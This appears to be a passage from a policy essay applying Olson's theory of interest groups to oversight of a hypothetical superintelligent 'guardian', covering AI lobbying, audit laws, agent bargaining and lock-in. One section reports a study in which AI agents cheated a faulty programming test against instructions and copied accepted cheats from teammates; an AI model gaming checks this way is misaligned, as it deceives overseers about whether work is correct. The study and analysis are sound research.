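A few AI companies have enough at stake to pay for lobbying by themselves, as Olson's arithmetic would predict. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). Anthropic spent nearly $2 million of that, on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold,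 *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Lobbying spending jumped that quarter as the industry faced the prospect of more regulation (Project On Government Oversight, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

These sums are small for companies of this size. Suppose a favorable decision would be worth $100 million to a company. Spending $8 million on lobbying would pay if it raised the chance of that decision by more than 8 percentage points.

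Much more money went into the 2026 midterm elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from a very small group of AI companies, executives and investors. The money went to groups that don't disclose their donors and to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts.

The largest donor network, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, favors stronger safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million. So at least some of the people who would lose from a given rule were organized too, contrary to the second premise.

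The spending also achieved little in the elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Public First supported Bores, who had co-authored a New York AI law called the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future opposed him. He lost, but to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate who lost. On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

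This is good evidence that a large, loosely organized public can defeat well-funded, organized interests when an issue is visible and people can vote on it directly. But a data center is unusually easy to oppose, because its neighbors can see it and bear much of the burden. Voters also rarely get to decide directly who may certify an AI audit.

Election results may also be a poor measure of influence. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. A donor can do little to change the result in a safe seat, but may get a more sympathetic hearing from the winner.

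#### The new market for AI audits

In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law requiring major developers of frontier AI to get an independent audit every year (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). In the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the profession the law describes doesn't exist yet. Whoever helps define that profession could influence who gets to join it.

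California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing in September. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, unregistered people may not conduct audits that assess compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Auditors will pay an annual fee, and the public will be able to report misconduct, according to a CalMatters digest of the bill. SB 813 sets up independent organizations to assess AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary and says the organizations must be independent of the companies they assess.

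A ban on unregistered auditors is the same kind of rule as the license in the example. Whether it creates a rent depends on how hard it is to register. A modest fee and a fair test of competence would keep out few good auditors.

Fathom, the organization that sponsored SB 813, has the clearest documented interest. An early draft of the bill would have protected developers from most injury lawsuits over AI products that a private body had certified. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) reports that Fathom hoped to become one of these bodies and estimated that only a handful of organizations, itself included, were likely to qualify. The committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards.

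An organization that promotes a law and hopes to fill the role it creates has a stake in the outcome. But people who believe certification would prevent harm would also want to help provide it, and an organization can say that few are qualified without trying to keep others out. Legislators also removed much of what could have made the role valuable when they weakened the protection from lawsuits and then left it out of the June 2026 draft.

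Auditing firms also have an interest. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, supported an early version of AB 1405, as Werner wrote in *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (2025) on the firm's website. A registry could bring the firm more business, but it could also expose it to complaints and discipline, so BABL AI's support doesn't show that it was seeking a rent.

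Some supporters had no comparable stake on record. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organization, backed both bills as a way to make AI safer and more accountable. The public case for outside audits is reasonable. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that they could reduce the conflicts of interest companies face when they check themselves, although it is still very hard to build tests that measure what they are supposed to.

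AI developers' motives are harder to judge. OpenAI supported both California bills and called for mandatory national requirements. Anthropic has also called for mandatory outside testing. A large company might welcome such rules because they burden smaller competitors more, though this doesn't fit the Illinois law well, since that law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The companies may also think the risks are serious, or prefer one predictable set of rules to many, and we can't determine from public statements which reason matters most.

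Opponents have interests too. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents software companies, some of which might have to pay for audits. But it rightly points out in its letter on SB 813 that a state designation can "itself convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public". An official title can therefore be valuable even in a voluntary scheme, which gives the people who award it some power over the market.

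#### Who appoints the overseers

The June 2026 draft of SB 813 also led to a small dispute over appointments. It proposed a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). The governor would have appointed five members, two of them from businesses that develop or use AI. The other two seats would have gone to the attorney general and the president of the board that regulates accountants, or people they chose.

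Encode, an advocacy group, asked that the legislature appoint a meaningful share of the commission's members so that no branch of government had undue influence. The bill's author agreed to let legislative leaders make two appointments. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. Both objections could be sincere, but organized groups were still willing to argue over who would sit on a commission that did not yet exist and whose standards the bill's author had described as voluntary. These groups would care far more about a council that could amend a guardian's mandate.

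#### Who would oppose too many audits

The second premise is more plausible for audits of a guardian than for present-day audits of AI companies. The companies have to pay for audits and give auditors access to their systems, so they and their trade associations have a strong reason to resist needlessly expensive rules. A guardian with no aims of its own would not lobby against unnecessary inspections, and the public would pay for them.

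Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the companies they inspect choose and pay them. If the public instead paid them for each inspection of the guardian, they would have a reason to recommend more inspections, and perhaps no organized group would have much reason to ask for fewer.

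## Whether a superintelligence would prevent or remove coalitions

Capable AI could weaken the advantage that narrow groups have over the public. AI agents could organize on people's behalf, or the guardian could stop narrow groups from profiting.

### Cheaper campaigns for both sides

AI makes campaigning cheaper for everyone, but medium-sized groups may be the first to benefit. In the earlier example, a rule was worth $1 million to an industry, and the campaign to win it cost $50,000. None of the industry's 1,000 equal firms would pay that much to gain $1,000. If AI cut the cost to $500, any one of them would profit from paying alone, so the industry would probably lobby. The 10 million consumers who would lose 20 cents each would still have no reason to spend $500 individually to stop the rule.

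An AI assistant could write an objection for less than 20 cents, but one objection among millions almost never changes the outcome. If every assistant sent one, the overseers would have to ignore most of them or rely on summaries.

A dispute over gas appliances in California shows how AI tools can help an organized campaign. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that more than 20,000 opposing comments had arrived through a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The agency usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item. Its staff contacted a small sample of the senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing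 about the messages.

The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. It isn't clear how the campaign used AI, and Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any such rules in court. The local gas company opposed the rules, but so did many residents who came to the meeting worried about the cost of new appliances, so this was not simply a narrow group defeating the public.

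### Bargaining between AI agents

Some people hope that AI will do more than make campaigns cheaper. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their dispute by private agreement if bargaining were cheap enough. It rarely is, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce the deal. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, thinks AI could remove most of these costs. (Seb Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.)

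In Krier's proposal, everyone has an AI agent that represents their preferences and can bargain with millions of other agents in seconds. If your child has asthma, your agent could quote a high price for diesel trucks to use your street, and each truck's agent would pay it or choose another route. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and set a joint price. Obadia (2026) describes a similar vision for a program at ARIA, a British government research agency.

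Agents could also make promises easier to rely on. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies AI agents when one side has to pay first and the other might not keep its promise. One solution is a contract that both sides can see and sign. Better contracts, especially if a guardian enforced them, could make it safer to pay an old producer to stop lobbying.

#### Free riding without bargaining costs

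Making bargaining easy doesn't remove the temptation to free-ride. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) point out that in a truly voluntary system, people first decide whether to bargain.

Suppose 10 households would each gain $100 from a flood wall that costs $290. Any three of them can pay for it. They would each pay about $97 and gain about $3 overall, while the other seven would gain $100 without paying. If exactly three take part, none of them will leave, because the remaining two couldn't afford the wall. But if nobody takes part, no household has a reason to start. And if joining the talks takes even $4 worth of time, the three would be better off not joining. If all 10 had to take part, each would pay $29 and gain $71 overall.

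Dixit and Olson's model likewise has outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small bargaining costs eliminate the efficient one. They found that a kind of coercion restores it. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that two people who can contract freely will reach an efficient deal, but in larger groups some may stay out to benefit from the others' agreement.

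Real people may do better than Dixit and Olson predicted. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted, particularly when the groups were larger. This is encouraging, but under Krier's proposal, an AI agent that tried only to save its owner money might free ride more than the owner would in person.

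Firms can face a similar problem. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate too much because part of the harm falls on other firms. Each firm does better by automating, no matter what the others do, so even free negotiation among them would fail.

#### Holdouts and starting rights

Krier proposes a way to deter homeowners from demanding absurd prices from a developer. They could form a club in which each owner privately states the least they would accept, and everyone gets the same payment if the deal goes ahead. An owner then gains little by exaggerating. But if the developer offers 100 owners $15,000 each and one of them would really lose $30,000, that owner will still refuse. Somebody must then either find more money or override the refusal.

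Krier would also charge people who repeatedly make inflated claims and require a group that vetoes a project to compensate everyone who loses from the veto. These measures might well work, but they are compulsory, as Dixit and Olson's result would lead us to expect.

The agents also need a rule for who starts with which rights. If residents have a right to clean air, the factory must pay them to pollute, and if the factory has a right to pollute, they must pay it to stop. Krier calls assigning these rights a constitutional choice and would leave changes to democratic politics. He also accepts that a poor farmer might sell a right cheaply because he needs cash. Under a guardian, the overseers might decide the starting rights, and a group could gain more from one favorable decision than from years of clever bargaining.

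The agents' loyalty also matters. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that results will depend partly on how firms design agents and make money from them. If auditing firms supplied the agents, they might be slow to identify unnecessary audits.

Personal agents would probably reduce the advantage small groups have, but not end it. They would help most where people stay passive because they don't know about a rule or can't find one another.

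### The guardian and Olson's secure autocrat

In his 1993 article, Olson explained why even a selfish ruler may serve his subjects. Roving bandits take everything they find, which leaves people with no reason to produce. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take more in the long run by taxing only part of what people earn. Olson's example was Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed heavily but suppressed bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to roving bandits.

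As in the sL test, how much the ruler spends on public goods depends on his share of national income, s. If he receives a third of any increase in that income, he stops spending when another dollar would raise it by less than $3. His subjects would be better off if he spent more, but they are still much better off than under anarchy.

For the same reason, he would want to fight other people's coalitions. In the earlier example, a licensing rule for auditors wasted $5 billion a year. If that waste reduced taxable output, an autocrat who collected a third of that output would lose about $1.7 billion a year, so he would want to repeal the rule. He would also tax his subjects as heavily as he profitably could and spend the money on palaces and armies.

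In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) proved that a self-interested majority redistributes less to itself than an autocrat does to himself, because its members also earn income in the market. If they earn a large enough share of the society's market income, they redistribute nothing to themselves.

#### A ruler that owns nothing

Olson's argument doesn't apply directly to a guardian, which collects no income for itself. Its share of society's income, s, is zero, so it has no selfish reason to provide public goods or resist a lobby, and none to overtax anyone. How it treats coalitions depends entirely on its mandate. If its mandate is to raise everyone's income, counting every dollar equally, it will act as if s were 1 and reject any policy that costs society more than society gains. If its mandate is only to prevent violence, it may protect the auditors'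 $5 billion of waste indefinitely.

An autocrat who let lobbies ruin the economy would lose revenue, which might prompt him to change course. A guardian with a badly written mandate would lose nothing, and might have no instruction to stop the damage even if it understood it perfectly.

In other respects a guardian improves on Olson's ruler. Olson thought autocracies rarely perform well for more than a generation, because a ruler who fears losing power will seize whatever he can now, nobody knows who will succeed him, and no court can hold him to his promises. A guardian that always followed a stable mandate would have none of these problems. Investors could rely on its promises, but so could the auditors if the mandate guaranteed their license.

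If the overseers can amend the mandate, their own incentives matter again. McGuire and Olson's result then supports making the overseers answer to a very large majority, since a council that needs the support of only a few professions could behave like a narrow lobby.

### Deciding which groups are legitimate

A mandate could require the guardian to break up distributional coalitions, but the people who write or interpret it would have to decide which groups those are. A superintelligence could estimate far better than any court how many deaths an extra year of medical training prevents. But it couldn't determine from the facts alone how much patients should pay to prevent one death, or whether a religious community's exemption is a basic freedom or an unfair privilege.

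Groups would then campaign over the answers. Suppose the guardian spares any organization that the overseers classify as a safety body, and the auditors earn $5 billion a year from their license. A $100 million campaign to keep that classification would pay for itself within a year if it raised their chance of success by more than 2 percentage points.

Narrow groups could also try to have others removed as coalitions, so the power of removal could become the most valuable thing for them to capture. Established auditors might ask the guardian to dissolve a newcomers' association as a cartel. More seriously, overseers who wanted to pass a self-serving amendment might classify its critics as a coalition.

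Honest mistakes could also do a lot of damage. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 groups are harmful, and the guardian, using its criteria, correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind. It would dissolve 950 harmful groups and 450 harmless ones, so about a third of the dissolved groups would be harmless. A superintelligence might make far fewer factual errors than this, but it couldn't correct errors in the criteria if it had to follow them.

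A safer mandate would let the guardian strike down limits on entry but require it to leave associations alone. Japan's government tried something similar when it restored the guilds in 1851 and required them to admit newcomers. Under this mandate, auditors could still meet, train one another and argue for more inspections, but they couldn't cap the number of licenses. People would still disagree about how hard the licensing exam should be, but a mistake there would do less harm than abolishing a useful association and would be easier to reverse.

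### Why subordinate AIs may not be neutral

A guardian might leave routine inspections and minor rulings to many lesser AI systems. The premises guarantee that the guardian follows its mandate, but they don't guarantee that these systems would apply the rules neutrally, even though salary and status would not influence them.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

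Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In a second experiment, where agents could read a record of their teammates' work, 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

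These agents were not a coalition, since they weren't bargaining for a larger share of anything. But favoritism could spread among AI officials even without a coalition. If an AI inspector approved a careless audit and the official record showed it as accepted, other inspectors might take this as permission to do the same. An interest group would then need to win over only the first inspector.

Corrections worked best when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent copied one recorded as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent.

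The results may not apply to other kinds of work, because every task was a programming problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The model Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so AI systems don't have to behave this way. But agents that rarely cheated alone often cheated when they were with other agents, so overseers would need to test AI inspectors in groups.

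### Which ways of removing coalitions would remain

Most of the forces that have weakened coalitions in the past would disappear or change under a guardian.

| What has weakened coalitions | Under a guardian |
|---|---|
| War and revolution | Gone by stipulation |
| Military pressure from rival states | Gone by stipulation |
| People and businesses moving elsewhere | Possible only if laws still differ between places |
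| Reform by an elected government | Possible unless the mandate protects the privilege |
| New technology | Possible unless groups win rules against it |
| Competition among overseers | Possible if the mandate divides their power |

#### Exit

In an article for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that moving away is often a better check on government than voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to learn about policy. A family choosing where to live has more reason to inform itself because its decision settles the outcome. Somin's main objection to world government is that people would have nowhere else to go, though he concedes that such a government might open borders within its territory.

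A guardian could keep the peace without being a world government, leaving a hundred jurisdictions to set their own taxes and licensing laws. A city whose builders overcharged would then lose residents to its neighbors. The ability to move could restrain ordinary coalitions in this way, but not the ones that form around the guardian's oversight, because its mandate would apply everywhere.

#### Decay and renewal

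Hanson, in a post on Overcoming Bias, compares a world government with firms and industries to judge whether it would decay. Older firms tend to grow more slowly, but industries with many firms keep innovating because new firms can replace old ones. Innovation falls when a few firms dominate an industry. Hanson thinks globally coordinated regulation can also reduce innovation, and gives nuclear power as an example. He suspects that global governance may resemble a single firm more than an industry.

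Hanson argues from analogy and leaves the answer open. One of his examples is large software systems, which decay because programmers keep making haphazard changes until every part depends on every other. This example may not apply to a guardian, because a superintelligence could redesign a whole legal code at once. However, the people who profited from the old code would still object, and the guardian could overrule them only if its mandate allowed it to.

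Hanson asks whether it would be enough to keep global institutions simple and modular. That would make bad rules easier to replace one at a time, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to replace them. In an industry, competition provides that reason.

#### New technology

AI could also destroy the business that supports a coalition. In an April 2026 post on Econlib, Max Molden uses German tax advisers as an example. Complicated tax law brings them clients, and their income pays for lobbying against simpler law. If AI could prepare tax returns at a fraction of the cost, the advisers would have less money to lobby with, and it would become easier to simplify the law.

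Molden expects them to resist by asking for a law that would make AI-prepared tax returns invalid without a human professional's stamp. He predicts they would justify it by citing data privacy or liability. He calls AI a window of opportunity, but not a guaranteed solution.

Whether AI ruins the coalition or enriches it could depend on that law. Suppose an adviser spends $400 preparing a tax return and charges $500, and AI then cuts the cost to $20. If anyone may sell the service, the price falls towards $20 and the adviser's profit disappears. If every return needs a stamp from one of a limited number of advisers, the price can stay near $500, and the profit on each return rises from $100 to about $480.

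This is a serious problem for the guardian scenario. Its fourth premise, that humans retain an oversight apparatus, may already require human sign-off. If so, auditors and interpreters would start with a requirement that the tax advisers would have to lobby for. Technology could still reduce the number of people needed for oversight, but it couldn't replace them all without ending human oversight.

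New technology also brings new lobbies. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race in which policymakers try to learn how to regulate an industry before it becomes strong enough to stop them. The first firms to succeed can lobby for standards that suit their own methods and shut out later rivals. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all US federal lobbyists, had already reported lobbying on AI. Fair rules for a guardian's auditors would likewise be easiest to set before the profession existed, but that is also when people would know least about what the auditors needed to do.

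#### Competition among overseers

If several independent bodies shared the oversight, a group that captured one of them wouldn't control the rest. But Callander warns that where agencies' powers overlap, firms and activists can seek out the agency most favorable to them.

Suppose each of five panels has a 20 percent chance of granting an unjustified exemption, and the panels decide independently. A group that needs approval from only one panel has a 67 percent chance of success, while a group that needs all five has a chance of about 1 in 3,000. But requiring all five to agree makes bad exemptions hard to end. If each panel has an 80 percent chance of approving a sensible repeal, all five will approve it only about a third of the time.

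The mandate could allow an exemption only if all five panels agree to it, and let any one of them end it. That would put the burden on the people who want special treatment. It would also let the panel least sympathetic to a religious minority block or end that minority's exemption. And a group rich enough to lobby one panel would probably lobby them all, so the panels' decisions might not be independent.

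### Expiry dates, reviews and general rules

A mandate could make each privilege expire automatically after, say, 20 years unless the overseers renewed it. In the earlier example, which had no repeal, 1,000 groups together won 100 new privileges a year, and the total reached about 95,000 after 1,000 years.

| Chance of renewal at each deadline | Average life of a privilege | Number at which privileges level off | Reviews each year |
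|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 years | 4,000 | 200 |
| 90% | 200 years | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 2,000 years | 200,000 | 10,000 |

Even a rule that usually fails to end a privilege can keep privileges from accumulating forever. But frequent renewals require more reviews, and overloaded overseers are likely to approve whatever is in front of them. Regular deadlines also let overseers sell the same favor repeatedly.

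Expiry dates have a mixed record in the United States. Congress introduced a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981, extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2015. That may have been good policy. A tax credit for blending ethanol into gasoline did lapse at the end of 2011, along with a tariff on imported ethanol. Opponents of the credit only had to block an extension, which is much easier than passing a repeal. However, the ethanol industry still benefited from a law that required fuel companies to use its product.

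An expiry date works against a coalition only if the rule that replaces its privilege is worse for its members. American farm programs generally come up for renewal about every five years, and they have survived since the 1930s. If Congress lets them lapse, laws from 1938 and 1949 come back into effect, with much higher support prices for products such as milk. The deadline therefore puts pressure on people who want to cut the subsidies as well as on farmers.

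Periodic reviews have a similar weakness. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, most American states adopted "sunset" laws, under which an agency closes unless legislators renew it, as they usually have. By Olson's reasoning, license holders are the people most likely to attend a review of their licensing board.

The procedure for closing American military bases worked better. In each of five rounds between 1988 and 2005, a commission drew up a list of bases to close, and Congress could stop the closures only by rejecting the whole list, which it never did. A member might have fought hard for one local base, but few would give up the savings from all the other closures to keep it. Overseers could likewise put all the privileges expiring in a given year into one package, so that no group could save its own without defending the rest.

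Another method is to rewrite all the laws at once, as Justinian did with Roman law. Hanson compares this to reorganizing old software, which makes it easier to change for a while but rarely saves it for good. Overhauls would probably have to be repeated, and each would give coalitions a chance to add rules that favor them.

#### Rules that apply to everyone

General rules, such as letting anyone who passes the same exam become an auditor, are meant to prevent privileges from arising. Some evidence from international trade suggests that such rules can work. Members of the World Trade Organization must generally give all other members the same tariff rates, and Somin credits the organization and its predecessor with a meaningful reduction in protectionism. The rule has large exceptions, such as those for regional trade agreements. Exporters also had a strong interest in opening foreign markets,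 so some organized groups supported the rule while others opposed it. A general rule about auditing might have no organized support.

Constitutional limits have a weaker record. Somin observes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time, often during crises. A guardian that prevented catastrophes would remove many of those crises. But Somin notes that politicians also abandon constitutional limits in ordinary times when it suits their party.

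Expiry and review can threaten protections that ought to last. If every special rule ended after 20 years, a religious minority would have to win its exemption again each generation, and critics of the overseers might have to do the same for their freedom to criticize. The mandate could exempt basic rights from expiry, but groups would then try to have their privileges classified as rights. The coastal households, for instance, might claim that their exemption protected their right to a home.

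A guardian could enforce a deadline on a privilege more reliably than any legislature, because it wouldn't forget the date or need campaign money from the group that holds the privilege. This would help only if the overseers couldn't amend the deadline. Otherwise, every coalition with an expiring privilege would have a reason to join the others in abolishing deadlines.

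## Whether slow adaptation would do harm under a guardian

A coalition that survives every deadline does serious harm only if it keeps something important from changing. Olson was mainly concerned with how quickly an economy changes. A society can also be slow to respond to danger or to correct its own rules, and under a guardian the most important of those rules would be the mandate.

### Growth, protection and revision

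A guardian could make up for much of the harm that slow economic adaptation does. It might invent better medicines and machines itself, and slightly slower growth would matter less to people who were already rich than it does to people today. Even if coalitions slowed growth somewhat, the economy could be several times as large after a century. But people could still die if a coalition kept a new medicine off the market and the mandate didn't let the guardian overrule it.

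Slow human responses to danger should do little harm either, because the guardian, by assumption, prevents catastrophes. To do so, it would need authority to act before the overseers agreed. If a new virus would spread around the world unless someone contained it within three days, and the overseers needed three months to decide, a guardian that had to wait for them would fail to stop it.

Revising the mandate is different, because a guardian that follows its mandate can't replace an instruction just because the instruction is bad. It could warn the overseers, but if they did nothing, it would keep carrying out the instruction.

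The guardian's competence could then make the error worse. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson distinguishes a government's effectiveness at its tasks from the adaptiveness of the society it produces, and expects competent governance with bad goals to reduce that adaptiveness faster. He means "adaptive" in the biological sense, so a cruel society could be adaptive. But the argument also applies to injustice. People can often evade an unjust law if the police are few and careless, but a guardian would enforce it thoroughly and carefully.

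In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) likewise distinguishes avoiding catastrophes such as extinction from improving the futures in which humanity survives. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that even an abundant future could be a moral catastrophe, because a truly great future is a narrow target. If they are right, a guardian could keep everyone rich and safe and still preserve such a catastrophe.

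### What people would still need to change

Some instructions would turn out to be mistakes. Suppose the mandate requires the guardian to prevent fatal accidents wherever it can. The drafters had fires and crashes in mind, but the guardian also closes the mountains to climbers and the sea to swimmers. Telling the guardian to follow what the drafters meant would solve this problem, but it would not help with questions they disagreed about or never considered.

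Exceptions can become unfair even if their wording stays the same. In the earlier example, the overseers let 500 households stay on a protected coast because they already lived there. Two hundred years later, none of those people would be alive, but whoever had inherited or bought their houses would still have the coast to themselves.

Moral views also change. In 1800 slavery was legal in much of the world, and the law often treated enslaved people as ordinary property. A guardian that faithfully enforced the property law of 1800 would have returned everyone who escaped. We probably hold some views today that later generations will find as shocking, and we don't know which ones.

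New kinds of minds might be the hardest case. If the mandate protected only humans, and people later created billions of digital minds that could suffer, the guardian would have no duty to protect them. But if the mandate gave every digital mind a vote, somebody could make 10 billion copies of a loyal one and outvote humanity. The people writing the mandate could hardly settle such questions before anyone knew what these minds were like.

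### How an early mistake could protect itself

People who benefit from a mistake may also control whether anyone corrects it. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, examined economic reform in formerly communist countries. In his model, the winners are responsible when reform stalls, as Slantchev explains in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*. Analysts had expected reform to make things worse before it made them better, which suggests that the main threat comes from the people it hurts at first. But suppose a government lets traders export oil at the world price while keeping the domestic price far below it. Traders who buy at home and sell abroad make a fortune, and those profits will end if the government finishes the reform.

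Britain's Parliament had a similar problem with its own membership. Until 1832 the growing city of Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own, while Old Sarum, a hill with almost no inhabitants, had two. Many of the people who had to approve reform benefited from the old arrangement. They eventually gave way, partly because they feared a revolution, which nobody would fear under a guardian.

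A simple model shows how much this kind of self-protection could matter. Suppose the overseers have a 20 percent chance of correcting an error in any decade. If that chance stays the same, the error has an 11 percent chance of surviving a century. But suppose the people who profit from the error use their gains to win allies, and this halves the chance of correction every decade, to 10 percent, then 5 percent, and so on. The error then has about a 65 percent chance of lasting forever, and if it is ever corrected, that will probably happen in the first 30 years.

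### Lock-in without interest groups

An error could also last for reasons unrelated to Olson's theory. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that events this century could shape the very long-term future. He relies on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all the work that humans can. The paper defines a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was really uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change, but only within a much smaller range of possibilities.

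MacAskill summarizes how a dominant power could use AGI to make a constitution last. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give that AGI control over the police and the military. It would store copies in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them. As the working AGIs learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

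The guardian scenario assumes most of this. In both cases, technology and unchallenged power make the arrangement last, without any need for interest groups. A dictator with loyal robots could lock in a constitution even in a society that had no lobbies. A country could also be full of coalitions without anything being locked in, because the next parliament might abolish their privileges. Showing that lock-in is possible therefore wouldn't confirm Olson's theory, and lock-in could still happen even if he was wrong about sclerosis.

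But the two could reinforce each other. Coalitions could influence the wording of a mandate and then block amendments, while technology enforced the mandate forever. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" resembles the self-protecting error above. In it, leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, and then another 40.

MacAskill expects the variance in the plausible values the future could have to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgment, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. The case that AGI could make lock-in possible is stronger than the case that people would choose to use it this way. As evidence that they would, MacAskill points to the many rulers who have purged their rivals or suppressed other religions.

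Lasting values need not be rigid. MacAskill includes values that specify how they can be revised. A guardian's mandate could permanently guarantee a fair procedure for amending the mandate. If that guarantee ruled out futures without such a procedure, it would be lock-in by Finnveden and colleagues' definition, but it would make errors easier to correct.

### Why people might want change to be slow

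A mandate that is easy to change could be more dangerous than one that cannot be changed. A hasty amendment might give one faction control of the guardian, and that faction could then abolish the procedure for reversing the amendment.

Suppose a single council can amend the mandate, and a faction has a 1 percent chance of taking it over in any decade. The chance of a takeover within 1,000 years is about 63 percent. If amendments need the consent of two councils, and the faction has to take over both in the same decade, the chance falls to about 1 percent, provided the councils are independent.

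In political science, a "veto player" is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, argues that policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players rises and their views move further apart. In 1987, for example, members of what became the European Union agreed to decide many questions by a large majority instead of unanimously. Each government lost its veto over those questions, and within five years the members had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market.

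An extra veto player makes no difference if its views lie between those of the existing ones, because it will accept any change they all prefer. So ten professional bodies with the same interest as the auditors would offer little more protection than the auditors alone. The veto players would have to want different things to guard against a seizure.

Some people also worry that competition could take the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future" and gives farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi thinks competition between digital minds could change values in a similar way. A world government could prevent this by banning practices that give their users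 an advantage, and AGI systems could preserve values by resetting any copy whose goals had drifted.

A guardian could do both. Assadi leaves open how bad an unchosen future would be and warns that trying to prevent one may fail or create serious risks of its own. One such risk is that the guardian would preserve the wrong values.

### Evidence that groups make policy and growth steadier

Interest groups could act as informal veto players, since politicians may avoid changes that organized groups oppose. If so, countries with more groups should have steadier policy.

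The evidence mostly fits this. *Special-Interest Groups and Volatility* (Wilson, Heckelman and Coates, 2007) found that, among 108 countries, those with more interest groups had less volatile growth. *Democracy and Volatility* (Wilson, Coates and Heckelman, 2008) found that they also had steadier policy, which explained only part of the steadier growth. *Interest Groups, Democracy, and Policy Volatility* (Heckelman and Wilson, 2016) found the link between interest groups and steadier policy for only some measures of policy, and it depended on how polarized a society was.

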